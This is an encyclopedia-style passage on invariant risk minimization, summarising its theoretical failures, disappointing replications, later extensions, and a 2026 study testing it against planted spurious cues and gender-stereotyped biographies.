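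The approximation introduces further failures. For nonlinear networks, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a classifier that comes extremely close to the optimum but relies on unstable features for most test inputs, and does worse than chance when the test environment is different enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that IRMv1 failed most clearly on coloured digits when colour, rather than the digit, was the stable feature.

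Independent tests were often disappointing. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on another set of coloured digits, dividing the data into environments in two ways. The method never beat ordinary training, although a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. Lopez-Paz, one of the method's inventors, conceded in December 2026 that the evidence for its superiority "was limited". He blames the approximations and the few bits of information in each label.

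### Tests and extensions since 2024

Some researchers try to do without collected environments. *diffIRM* (2025), a method for predictions on networks that change over time, trains a second model to alter the environment-related parts of the input so that the predictor fails. Its penalty is the gap between the predictor's loss in each generated environment and the loss of a predictor trained on that environment alone. This measures the original condition more directly than IRMv1 does, but only for the variation the second model can generate.

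*Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) applies the bottleneck to graphs, with beta on the compression term, and relies on compression to remove spurious features. It defines the stable features as sufficient for the task, which assumes the fully informative case. With noisy labels, as in the original coloured digits, this objective could keep the spurious feature. The evidence for the combined method is somewhat better on calibration. A calibrated model is one for which events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Yoshida and Naganuma, who found the combined method consistently calibrated across data sources.

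In the most favourable recent test of invariance without compression, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*) planted misleading cues in each of three text collections, in three different ways, and reversed them at test time. IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data, where the cues still worked. Even a small difference between the two training environments helped, and larger differences tended to help more.

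They also used real biographies, with the person's profession as the target. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of the biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, though for attorneys and paralegals it stayed below 50%.

The training objective has no term for gender, but Grunenwald and colleagues needed gender labels to build the environments. They also describe earlier work in which natural divisions of the data, such as genres of text, brought little benefit. Their experiment measures accuracy, not leakage of gender information. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, so the classifier's input vectors contain as much information about gender as before.
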